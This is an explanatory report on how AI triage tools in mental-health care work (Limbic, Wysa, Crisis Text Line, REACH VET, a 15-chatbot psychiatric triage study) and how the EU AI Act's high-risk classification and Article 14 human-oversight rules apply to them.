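# Human oversight of AI in mental-health care: what the EU AI Act requires and how over-reliance on automated triage undermines it

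## How AI sorts people who seek mental-health care

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need care and at what level. In mental health, the results range from self-help or a routine appointment to immediate assessment in hospital. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, so someone in danger waits. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, which uses up appointments that others need and can send a person to an emergency department unnecessarily.

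Many services now use artificial intelligence (AI) software for part of triage, usually with a clinician as the named decision-maker. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will make human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk, from December 2027 at the earliest. People will have to be able to monitor such a system in use, understand its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer is the person a hospital or clinic assigns to this task, in triage usually a clinician. The best-documented examples of AI triage come from the United Kingdom and the United States, where the Act does not govern their use. They illustrate the technology and the work around it, but they don't show how to comply with the Act.

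### From first contact to treatment

An adult in England who has felt low and anxious for months can apply to NHS Talking Therapies, the National Health Service's programme of psychological treatment for anxiety and depression. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, lists five steps in *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025): presentation, referral, the start of the pathway, assessment and next steps. Triage happens at referral. The service checks whether the person is at risk, is old enough and has a family doctor in the right area, and it may also consider whether talking therapy is likely to suit them. If something suggests danger, a healthcare professional contacts them. People for whom the service is unsuitable receive a letter instead of an assessment.

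The applicant may well make the referral through a chatbot. About 40% of Talking Therapies services use Limbic Access, by NICE's July 2025 count. Its maker, Limbic, says 45% of services use it and that it has served more than 500,000 patients. The chatbot collects contact details and symptoms and gives the standard questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression, and the GAD-7, which has seven about anxiety. A machine-learning model infers the most likely problems from the answers. If the result is uncertain, the model selects further questionnaires, for example on panic disorder or social anxiety.

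The clinician receives a report in the patient's electronic record before the assessment. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Limbic's own researchers, describes its layout. The report opens with the patient's risk level and a notice that the referral came through Limbic. It then lists the primary and secondary problems that the model inferred, what the patient hopes for, the conditions for which symptoms pass the clinical threshold, and the questionnaire scores. If the answers indicate acute risk, such as an intention to die by suicide, the chatbot immediately directs the patient to emergency services and sends the service a "crisis alert".

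The intake tool also summarises, and clinicians seem to like it. Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 practitioners in nine services, who reported less mental strain and easier assessments with the tool's report than without it. These self-reports do not show whether the assessments were more accurate, and some of the experts who advised NICE worried that such algorithms may present information selectively and so steer the clinician towards a wrong diagnosis. More ambitious summaries are still proposals. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brief that would combine health records, laboratory results and questionnaires, and list treatment options for the clinician to weigh.

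Software can also recommend where a person should go. Another NHS chatbot, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, does this in a narrow way. It immediately directs people elsewhere if they don't meet the service's rules on age or location, and it flags others for professional review under criteria that each service sets. Professionals receive a report on the people it doesn't redirect. This is closer to an eligibility check than to a clinical judgement about the level of care. General-purpose chatbots go further when people ask them whether a problem can wait, and they do so before any service knows about the person.

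Crisis lines can use AI to decide whom to answer first. *Detecting Crisis*, by the US charity Crisis Text Line, describes the system the charity used in late 2017. Neural networks estimated each person's risk of suicide from their opening message and moved those at highest risk to the front of the queue. One texter wrote that they had just taken an overdose of lithium, and a counsellor answered within 20 seconds. By the charity's own figures, the model identified 86% of people at severe and imminent risk and missed the other 14%. In a 2020 interview with Tri States Public Radio, the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, still described the same process, in which an algorithm ranks texters by severity and a volunteer with about 30 hours of training then replies.

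Patients already in care can go through triage without asking for anything. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a programme called REACH VET, which computes a risk score for every patient in its health system. Each month, according to Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) in *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, a statistical model uses past suicidal behaviour, diagnoses, prescriptions and use of services to estimate each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. The programme flags the highest 0.1%, about 6,800 people a month in 2021. A coordinator at each hospital sees the list on a dashboard, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). McCarthy, in the VA slide presentation *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, writes that the coordinator finds the right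 clinician for each veteran, and that clinician re-evaluates the care, considers strengthening it, contacts the veteran and records what happened.

The VA's original working model used 61 predictors. Its successor, in use since June 2025, has 650. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* states that the new model's developers used data on more than 7 million veterans.

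A comparable system is under development in the EU. *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) describes how GGzE, a Dutch mental-health institution, built a model to predict suicides and suicide attempts within a month among inpatients with severe mental illness. The developers trained it on the records of 5,044 patients and included the emotional tone of clinicians' daily notes as a predictor. GGzE has not yet used the model in care, but plans a small pilot in which professionals keep full responsibility for every assessment.

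### Why psychiatric urgency is hard to judge

In general medicine, staff can often judge urgency from vital signs, blood tests and scans. Psychiatry has few such measurements, as Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. A clinician has to infer urgency from what people report about their thoughts, how their symptoms have developed, and how their lives have changed. Some patients also lack insight into their condition. A person in a manic state may want to discuss a magnificent business plan, and a person with paranoid beliefs may want advice about the neighbours. In these cases the content of the request is the symptom, and recognising this often takes a relative's account or knowledge of the person's history.

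Asking patients directly about suicidal thoughts misses many of those at risk. *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events*, an American cohort study, cites evidence that between a third and a half of patients denied suicidal thoughts before a fatal or non-fatal attempt. McCarthy reports that in the VA's data, 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. Both NHS chatbots collect this questionnaire. Patients who screened positive did face a higher risk, so the answer is still informative.

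Experts also disagree about whether statistical prediction fills the gap. The VA scores its patients every month, while in England NICE advises against using prediction models to judge whether someone who has self-harmed will do so again. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* notes that NICE's advice is itself based on very thin evidence, from only two studies.

Clinicians also disagree with one another about the same case. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians sort 112 written cases into four levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. Each case received between five and eight ratings. Two clinicians who had rated the same case chose the same level 63% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Fleiss' kappa, a common statistic for agreement among several raters, corrects for it:

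κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the raters used each level. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The clinicians' kappa was 0.502, so their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Their P_o was 0.631, which implies a P_e of about 0.26. They disagreed most over the two middle levels.

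Psychiatrists with more time might agree more often. The records identify only one of the 50 raters as a psychiatrist and seven as family doctors; for 38 the specialty is unknown or nonspecific. The raters spent under two minutes on a typical case. Even so, their level of agreement matters for oversight, because the average agreement between a clinician and a chatbot in the same study was 58%, only five points lower than between two clinicians. A clinician's disagreement with the software, much like one with a colleague, therefore does not by itself show who is wrong.

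### How fifteen chatbots rated the same cases

To produce the 112 cases, two consultant psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition, such as depression or psychosis, with a risk, such as suicide, self-neglect or harm to dependent children. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then wrote one case for each combination at each of the four levels of urgency. A separate run of the same model checked the cases, and one of the psychiatrists then screened them all and excluded none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a lay message of some 560 words, about three-quarters of them in the patient's own voice and the rest from a relative or friend. Fifteen chatbots from eight companies each received one message per case, with definitions of the four levels and instructions to return a level, reasons and a confidence rating without asking questions. Of the 1,680 trials, 1,674 gave a usable result.

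The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. Seven chatbots missed none, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick together accounted for 14 of the 23 misses. In every miss, the chatbot advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours.

All 23 misses came from nine of the 28 emergency cases. Seven chatbots under-rated the same case, a person with severe panic disorder who had gone five days without adequate intake, had hardly slept and could not stay safe without supervision. In most of the misses, the chatbot accurately described the person's collapse in functioning, then justified a lower urgency rating by citing the absence of suicidal intent, violence or another textbook sign of emergency. An overseer who skims such an explanation will see the relevant facts and may overlook the wrong conclusion.

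The chatbots far more often rated cases as too urgent, which accounted for 763 of their 786 wrong ratings (97%). They rated 94% of emergencies correctly but only 46% of routine cases and 20% of those that needed assessment within a week. Four chatbots got none of the 28 cases at that level right. Some of this imbalance depends on the answer key, because clinicians also tended to rate cases as more urgent than the level GPT-5.4 had written them for. When scored against cases on which at least three-quarters of the clinicians agreed, the chatbots missed 8.1% of emergencies (35 of 430 trials), and the share of errors that were too urgent fell to 85%.

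Much of the error came from each chatbot's cut-offs between levels of urgency. All the chatbots ranked the cases in a broadly similar order of urgency. When the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to each chatbot's rating tendencies, average accuracy rose from 51% to 68% and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies, although they tested the adjustment only on reworded versions of the same cases. Without this adjustment, chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Whoever sets the cut-offs therefore also determines the overseer's workload, which consists of many exaggerated ratings and an occasional missed emergency.

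The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a clinician would therefore have caught none of those emergencies.

These results probably overstate the chatbots' performance in one respect. Every message contained all the facts needed to choose the right level, whereas real people leave things out, and the researchers did not test whether the chatbots would notice missing facts and ask for them. The cases were synthetic, no patient took part, and the researchers queried the underlying models directly, without the extra safety layers of consumer products. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a trial with very different results, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies in a set of 60 general medical cases. The newest chatbots in the psychiatric study date from March 2026. Later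 models may do better, but in the four product families where the researchers could compare an older version with a newer one, emergency detection changed little and sometimes worsened. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes health chatbots and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

### Advice to a clinician, or a path already settled

No clinician reviewed the chatbot's answers in that experiment. In working services, whether a clinician is involved depends on where the software is used in the process. Limbic's report goes to a clinician who is about to speak with the patient. If the inferred problem is wrong, the clinician can ask again and record something else. NICE's committee judged the NHS chatbots to be low-risk because they gather information, people can still apply in other ways, and a professional makes the clinical judgement.

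The committee's clinical experts objected that turning people away without a formal clinical assessment does not fit the Talking Therapies manual. The companies answered that their products do not automatically exclude anyone. But according to the guidance, Wysa immediately redirects people who fail the eligibility rules. They may still be able to apply by telephone, but no clinician has looked at their case when they are redirected. The committee also noted a lack of evidence on what happens to people a service refers elsewhere.

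A crisis-line ranking works in this second way for everyone in the queue, because the order is set before a counsellor reads anything. REACH VET works in both ways. A clinician reviews the care of each flagged veteran and may conclude that nothing needs to change. The programme prompts no review for the other 99.9%. Meerwijk and colleagues stress that suicidal patients below the cut-off still receive care under the VA's ordinary guideline, but somebody has to notice them by other means. An overseer can correct a wrong risk level on a report they receive, but has to check the bottom of a list to find someone wrongly placed there.

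## Which mental-health systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, so a tool that affects a patient's care can fall outside the requirement. Article 6 defines high-risk systems in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that need an independent safety check before sale, including much medical software. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage and decisions about access to public healthcare.

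The detailed guidance on both definitions is still provisional. The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for comment on 19 May. The final version is due by the end of 2026, but as of early December there was no public sign that it had been adopted. Even the final version will not bind the courts, because, as the Commission notes, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

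Both definitions depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it, such as a hospital or clinic. Providers classify their own systems before launch, under the supervision of national authorities. They first have to decide whether the product is an AI system. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction or a recommendation. An online form that turns away everyone under 18 by a fixed rule probably doesn't qualify.

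### Software that counts as a medical device

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation checks it against the law before sale. One of the listed laws is the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), under which these organisations are called notified bodies.

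Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating a disease. Rule 11 classifies the software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible damage. Some monitoring software has its own classes, and all other software is class I. A notified body must assess software in class IIa or above, while makers of class I software normally certify it themselves.

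A tool that rates suicide risk to help a clinician choose the right care informs a treatment decision, and a mistake could lead to death. On the wording of Rule 11, it belongs at least to class IIa and arguably to class III, which makes it high-risk under Article 6(1). The clinician's involvement doesn't change this, because Rule 11 is written for software whose output someone else uses to make decisions. Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends heavily on the maker's claims about its purpose. A chatbot sold to assess the severity of depression has a medical purpose, but the maker of a very similar chatbot could say that it only collects information before an appointment, and might then argue that it isn't a medical device.

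A stand-alone triage tool would normally be the product itself. An AI module can also count as a safety component of a larger product if it is meant to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission counts a false negative as a possible failure and psychological trauma that seriously disrupts everyday life as harm to health. A module in a digital therapy programme that detects suicidal statements and alerts staff seems to qualify on both grounds.

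The AI Act may not treat tools that hospitals build for themselves as high-risk. Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a health institution make a device for its own patients without a notified body if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. Read literally, Article 6(1) of the AI Act doesn't cover such a device, because it doesn't need a third-party assessment. This might apply to GGzE, the Dutch institution with its own suicide-prediction model, although the same model would be high-risk if a company sold it to hospitals.

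### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III is an exhaustive list of specific uses in eight areas, including policing and education. Two entries under "essential services" matter most for mental-health triage.

Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for dispatching them. It also mentions "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", but the wording, read literally, refers to dispatching those systems. The European Commission's draft repeats this reading in its list of covered systems, but its examples treat the triage tool itself as high-risk. One example is software that decides the order of patients in an emergency department.

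Another example in the draft is a mental-health crisis triage chatbot, which analyses chat messages to an emergency mental-health service and assesses how severe and urgent each contact is. The draft classifies it as high-risk because it steers the response, could misclassify people and carries out the first emergency triage. The example assumes that the chatbot performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis, presumably because one that did would be a medical device and fall under Article 6(1). This line is hard to draw in psychiatry. Clinicians themselves judge urgency mainly from what people tell them, so it is difficult to see how software could rate a mental-health crisis without making something like a clinical assessment. The distinction matters little for now, because the chatbot is high-risk either way if the medical version needs a notified body. It would matter much more under the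 proposed reform of the MDR.

Crisis lines pose a different problem because the Act doesn't define an emergency call. The draft borrows a definition from EU telecoms law, which covers contact, including by text message, with an answering point that a public authority runs or the state recognises. Under the draft, ranking waiting calls by severity is high-risk even if a human call-taker makes the final decision. An EU helpline that worked like Crisis Text Line would rank its queue this way, but a charity's helpline may not be a recognised answering point. The chatbot example refers more loosely to "emergency mental health services", which may or may not include charities.

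Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A private company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated the task or asked for help with it, so outsourcing a public clinic's intake doesn't avoid the rule. A private clinic that uses AI to sort its own paying patients is outside point 5(a). It is less clear whether the point covers a self-employed psychotherapist who treats publicly insured patients.

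### Exemptions, and why triage tools rarely qualify

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system does no more than one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome;
- compare finished decisions with earlier ones to find patterns or deviations, with a proper human review before anything changes;
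- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The exemptions do not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). A medical device that must be assessed by a notified body therefore stays high-risk even if its task is modest.

The provider decides whether a condition applies, but the draft calls for a narrow reading. All the conditions rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence the decision. Scoring or ranking cases goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and producing a recommendation or evaluation of an individual case goes beyond preparatory work. Providers also can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into modules that look harmless on their own. If a summariser, a scoring model and a booking tool together influence who gets care, the draft classifies them as one system.

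A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. The Act takes its definition from EU data-protection law, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health. Sorting people by age alone need not be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement about them. Calculating someone's suicide risk is profiling, and so is inferring from their answers whether they have panic disorder. The rule makes sense because the exemptions are for systems that don't affect the substance of a decision, and a prediction about a person is usually meant to influence decisions about them.

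A provider can't avoid high-risk status by adding a clinician who signs off each result. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a use falls under Annex III, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it can't also be a reason to exempt them. Human involvement can still help a provider show that a system's task is only preparatory, and several of the draft's exempted examples depend on a person checking the output. The European Commission is trying to distinguish a reviewer who merely approves an evaluation from one who makes the evaluation with the software's support. This distinction makes sense in principle, but in a busy service the same clinician may do both at different times.

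### Hard cases

An intake tool that ranks the waiting list of a public therapy service is probably high-risk under point 5(a), as the draft interprets it. The draft classifies as high-risk a system that prioritises limited home-care hours among people who are already eligible, and it says of another system that prioritisation influences when people get access and whether they get effective access at all. It also treats the level of service a person receives as part of eligibility, which would cover a tool that chooses between self-help and therapy with a clinician. On this reading, the waiting-list tool could not use the exemptions if it ranked people by their predicted health. A provider could reasonably argue that point 5(a) covers only eligibility and that everyone on the list may already be eligible, particularly since the list in Annex III is exhaustive, and a court might agree. Point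 5(d) doesn't obviously apply, because the patients are not emergencies. If the ranking relies on a clinical judgement of need, the tool may be a medical device anyway.

The draft places software outside point 5(a) if it only recommends who should assess an application. In mental health, however, sending someone to the crisis team instead of the routine team is already a judgement about urgency. A tool that only decides which team receives a referral therefore fits better with another of the draft's examples, software that makes a first assessment of healthcare applications to determine whether they need closer examination. The draft treats that software as high-risk, even though a case handler decides to forward the applications.

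Programmes that look for patients at risk, as REACH VET does among American veterans, are also hard to classify. Under the draft, AI that proactively identifies people who need preventive care is outside point 5(a), as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access. A suicide-risk list is meant to get some patients extra attention from staff with limited time. It is hard to argue that this doesn't influence access, but the exclusion may be meant for simpler invitations to preventive care. Here too, a commercial product would probably meet Article 6(1) as a medical device, so the uncertainty about Annex III matters mainly for tools that don't.

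Appointment booking is the easiest case to classify. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page with the draft's examples, lists software that schedules medical appointments as outside point 5(d) because it is unrelated to life-threatening emergencies. A tool that offers every patient the next free slot does not obviously fall under point 5(a) either. If it reserves early slots for people whose answers suggest greater need, however, it is a triage tool.

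A summariser of clinical notes can be exempt if staff must still review the relevant information in the notes before making a decision. The draft discusses software that summarises medical reports for an official who grants or refuses healthcare benefits. It falls under point 5(a), but the provider can exempt it because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Services may find this condition inconvenient, since they usually buy a summariser to save staff from reading everything. The draft also exempts software that summarises a conversation with an applicant, if the case handler was present and can check the result. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a clinician who receives a summary of a chatbot interview, because the clinician was not present. A report like Limbic's also includes a risk level and inferred problems,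 which in an EU public service would be evaluations of the patient. The provider could not exempt such a report on the ground that the rest of it was only a summary.

Software that infers depression from a person's voice may also fall under point 1(c) of Annex III, which covers emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as recordings of the voice or face. Its preamble lists sadness and shame as emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but doesn't say where depression belongs. A provider could argue that depression is an illness, so detecting it is diagnosis. But low mood is one of the main symptoms of depression, and software that measures how flat or slow a voice is may be inferring sadness in order to detect depression. The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools also has an exception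 for medical reasons, which would be unnecessary if medical software never counted as emotion recognition.

The answer matters little at present for a product sold to diagnose depression, because Rule 11 would make it high-risk as a medical device. It matters a lot for a "wellbeing" app whose maker avoids medical claims, since point 1(c) may be the only part of Annex III that could apply. Software that reads typed text is a separate case because ordinary text is not biometric data. The GGzE model, for example, uses the emotional tone of clinicians' written notes.

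General-purpose chatbots are the least settled case. Many people ask them whether a mental-health problem can wait, and the providers know this. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose is assumed to include them, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests the opposite. A company that promotes its chatbot for health questions would therefore struggle to argue that crisis advice was not an intended use.

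But the advice must also match one of the listed uses, and it is unclear whether it does. A person who types a message at home has not made an emergency call in the telecoms-law sense, and no public authority is deciding whether to treat them. The closest match is "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", since a chatbot that tells someone to go to hospital tonight is doing triage in the ordinary sense of the word. However, the examples in the draft guidelines all involve an emergency service, an emergency department or another medical institution. If the Commission wants to include advice given directly to the public, it should say so in the final guidelines.

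If a crisis service sets up a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has classified as high-risk to sort incoming contacts, it changes the system's intended purpose and makes it high-risk under Article 25 of the Act. The service then takes on the provider's obligations as well as its own as deployer. A small clinic that writes instructions for an off-the-shelf chatbot could be in the same position.

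### When the rules start, and what happens to existing tools

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed both dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had given the law final approval by the end of June 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

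One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated by its research service in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, and were still developing the rest.

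An emergency triage tool can fall under both sets of rules. Under the European Commission's draft, Article 6(1) covers tools that are medical devices and meet its conditions, and point 5(d) covers the others. But the draft says a device can "also" be high-risk under Article 6(1), so it is not entirely clear whether its provider has to comply in December 2027 or August 2028.

Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Commission's draft gives that date as 2 August 2026. In a passage on credit scoring, however, the Commission refers to the date the high-risk rules begin to apply, which the Omnibus has moved to December 2027. A triage tool launched in early 2027 would be exempt only under the later date.

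Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. A private clinic has no such deadline and could keep an old triage tool for many years without any human-oversight duty under the Act, until the tool's design changes significantly. Banking law defines a significant change for some credit-scoring models, but triage providers have no equally obvious test for whether retraining a model on new patients, or replacing the language model inside a chatbot, ends the exemption.

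### The proposal to take medical devices out

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and the related regulation on laboratory tests. Much of the reform concerns certification, but one part would move both regulations from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. This would remove most of Article 6(1)'s effect on mental-health software.

Products under Section A laws must meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's draft, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 apply to products under Section B laws. A suicide-risk tool under Section B could therefore still be labelled "high-risk" while its provider and deployer lost the usual duties, including human oversight. Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to consider the Act's requirements when it writes detailed rules for products already in Section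 B, such as cars and aircraft. A similar provision for medical devices could later restore an oversight duty, but only once the Commission had written that duty into its rules.

The MDR would not fill the gap by itself, because it has no human-oversight requirement. It does require manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use and to consider users' training and knowledge. These duties can lead to a clearer screen or better instructions, but they don't require a manufacturer to make an AI recommendation easy to override or a hospital to assign a competent person to supervise the system.

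The reform would also affect which software needs an outside check. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal relaxes the classification rules for certain devices. If any triage software moved down to class I as a result, it would no longer need assessment by a notified body and would no longer fall under Article 6(1).

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, and the two institutions still have to agree on a common text. If they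 agree before August 2028 and keep the move to Section B, the Act's oversight duties may never take effect for medical device software.

TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, has objected the most loudly in public. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned in September of a "sector exit" from the AI Act alongside the MDR reform. In *Medizinprodukte*, a statement on the Council's position, it again objected to fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Its members earn money from independent checks, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its warning about a sector exit nevertheless follows from how few of the Act's articles apply to Section B.

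In mental-health triage, a crisis chatbot that performs no clinical assessment would remain high-risk under point 5(d), and its deployer would have to arrange human oversight from December 2027. Oddly, a chatbot that did perform one, and needed a notified body for that reason, would fall under Section B, and on the Act's present wording nobody would have a duty under the Act to oversee it.

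## What the AI Act's oversight rules require of makers and users

Two articles of the AI Act contain most of the rules on human oversight. Article 14 covers the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 covers the deployer, who must appoint those people and monitor the system in use. Neither article specifies how often an overseer has to check the output, or how many of the system's mistakes the overseer should catch. Technical standards and official guidelines should eventually provide these details, but those on oversight are still drafts or have yet to appear.

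In an invented example, a public crisis service lets people write in by web chat. An AI tool rates each opening message at one of four levels of urgency and moves the most urgent to the front of the queue. It also sends some people with minor problems to a self-help page. Counsellors answer messages in queue order. The psychiatric nurse leading the shift oversees the tool and sees the whole queue on a screen. Because the tool makes no diagnosis, it falls into the high-risk category for emergency triage systems under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

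### How the provider must design the system

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording, as the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, confirms. The first of the article's five paragraphs says the system must be designed, with suitable screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. "Effectively" is the most demanding word in the article. If the nurse could see only a ranked list of names and had to open another program to read what people had written, the provider would struggle to call the oversight effective.

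Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore can't offer oversight as a substitute for an accurate system. The paragraph also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the definition as a use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. In the crisis service, a provider could easily foresee that a tired night shift might stop reading the messages that the tool rates as routine.

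Under paragraph 3, the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a button that moves someone to the front of the queue is a built-in measure, while a rule that the nurse must read every "routine" message within ten minutes is a measure for the deployer. The provider, which does not run the service, must identify both kinds before the system goes on the market.

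Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For triage, Article 14 doesn't expressly require even one person to approve a rating before it takes effect, so the tool can reorder the queue by itself as long as the nurse can step in.

### What the overseer must be able to do

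Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate". Point (a) is the ability to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A single accuracy figure would not tell the nurse enough. The chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, for example, tended to miss emergencies that lacked a textbook sign of danger, and a nurse who knows about this pattern can look for it. To monitor the tool, the nurse, or a colleague who shares the oversight, would also need to see how its ratings change over time, because no single chat can show that it has rated fewer people as urgent since last week's update.

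Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions. The word "remain" suggests that one warning at the start of a job is not enough. Whether awareness reduces errors is an empirical question. When a triage tool orders the queue, a counsellor who answers the next person in line relies on it automatically. Being aware of this doesn't give the counsellor anything different to do unless the service also sets aside time for someone to look further down the queue.

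Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly, which is hard even with four plain labels. "High" might mean that a person needs an answer within minutes, or only that they seem worse off than most others waiting. If the label is relative, a person can drop from "high" to "medium" because three more people in danger have arrived, although their own condition hasn't changed. The Act mentions interpretation tools but doesn't prescribe any. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends counterfactual explanations in its non-binding guide to human oversight. These show which change in the input would have changed the result. For example, an explanation might show the nurse that a message would have counted as urgent if the writer had mentioned a plan for suicide. She would then also learn how much the tool depends on people volunteering that fact.

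Point (d) is the ability to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act doesn't define these verbs. In the crisis service, the nurse might choose not to use the tool for messages in a language it handles badly. She could disregard a rating by forming her own view of the message, and override it by changing "routine" to "immediate". Reversal is harder because it means undoing something already done. Someone the tool sent to the self-help page may have closed the chat without leaving a phone number. To make reversal possible, the provider could hold each redirection until a person has seen it, or have the tool ask for contact details first.

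Requiring a manager's approval for an override would be hard to reconcile with the words "in any particular situation", at least on a crisis line, where the delay could matter more than the error.

### What "stop" means when people are waiting

Point (e) covers the ability to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". That phrase suits a machine that is harmless when stopped, but when a triage tool stops, people are still waiting in the queue and more keep arriving.

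The safe state requirement makes more sense if a halted tool must leave staff a queue they can work with. A provider might argue that a blank screen is enough, because the literal wording refers to the state of the system, but this is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2, since a blank screen could itself endanger people's health. The provider then has to decide how to order the queue. It could keep the last ranking, which would leave later arrivals unranked, or switch to order of arrival, which is simple but doesn't account for how much danger each person is in.

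As a rough example, suppose 30 people are waiting for six counsellors, who are all free and spend 20 minutes on each chat. If they answer in order of arrival, the first six people get a reply at once and the last six wait 80 minutes. A person in immediate danger, who might be anywhere in the queue, waits 40 minutes on average. A ranking that works would get that person a reply at once. But if the nurse can skim an opening message in 30 seconds, she can sort all 30 by hand in 15 minutes. With 300 people waiting, sorting them would take her two and a half hours, and the stop button would be of little practical use unless many more staff could help.

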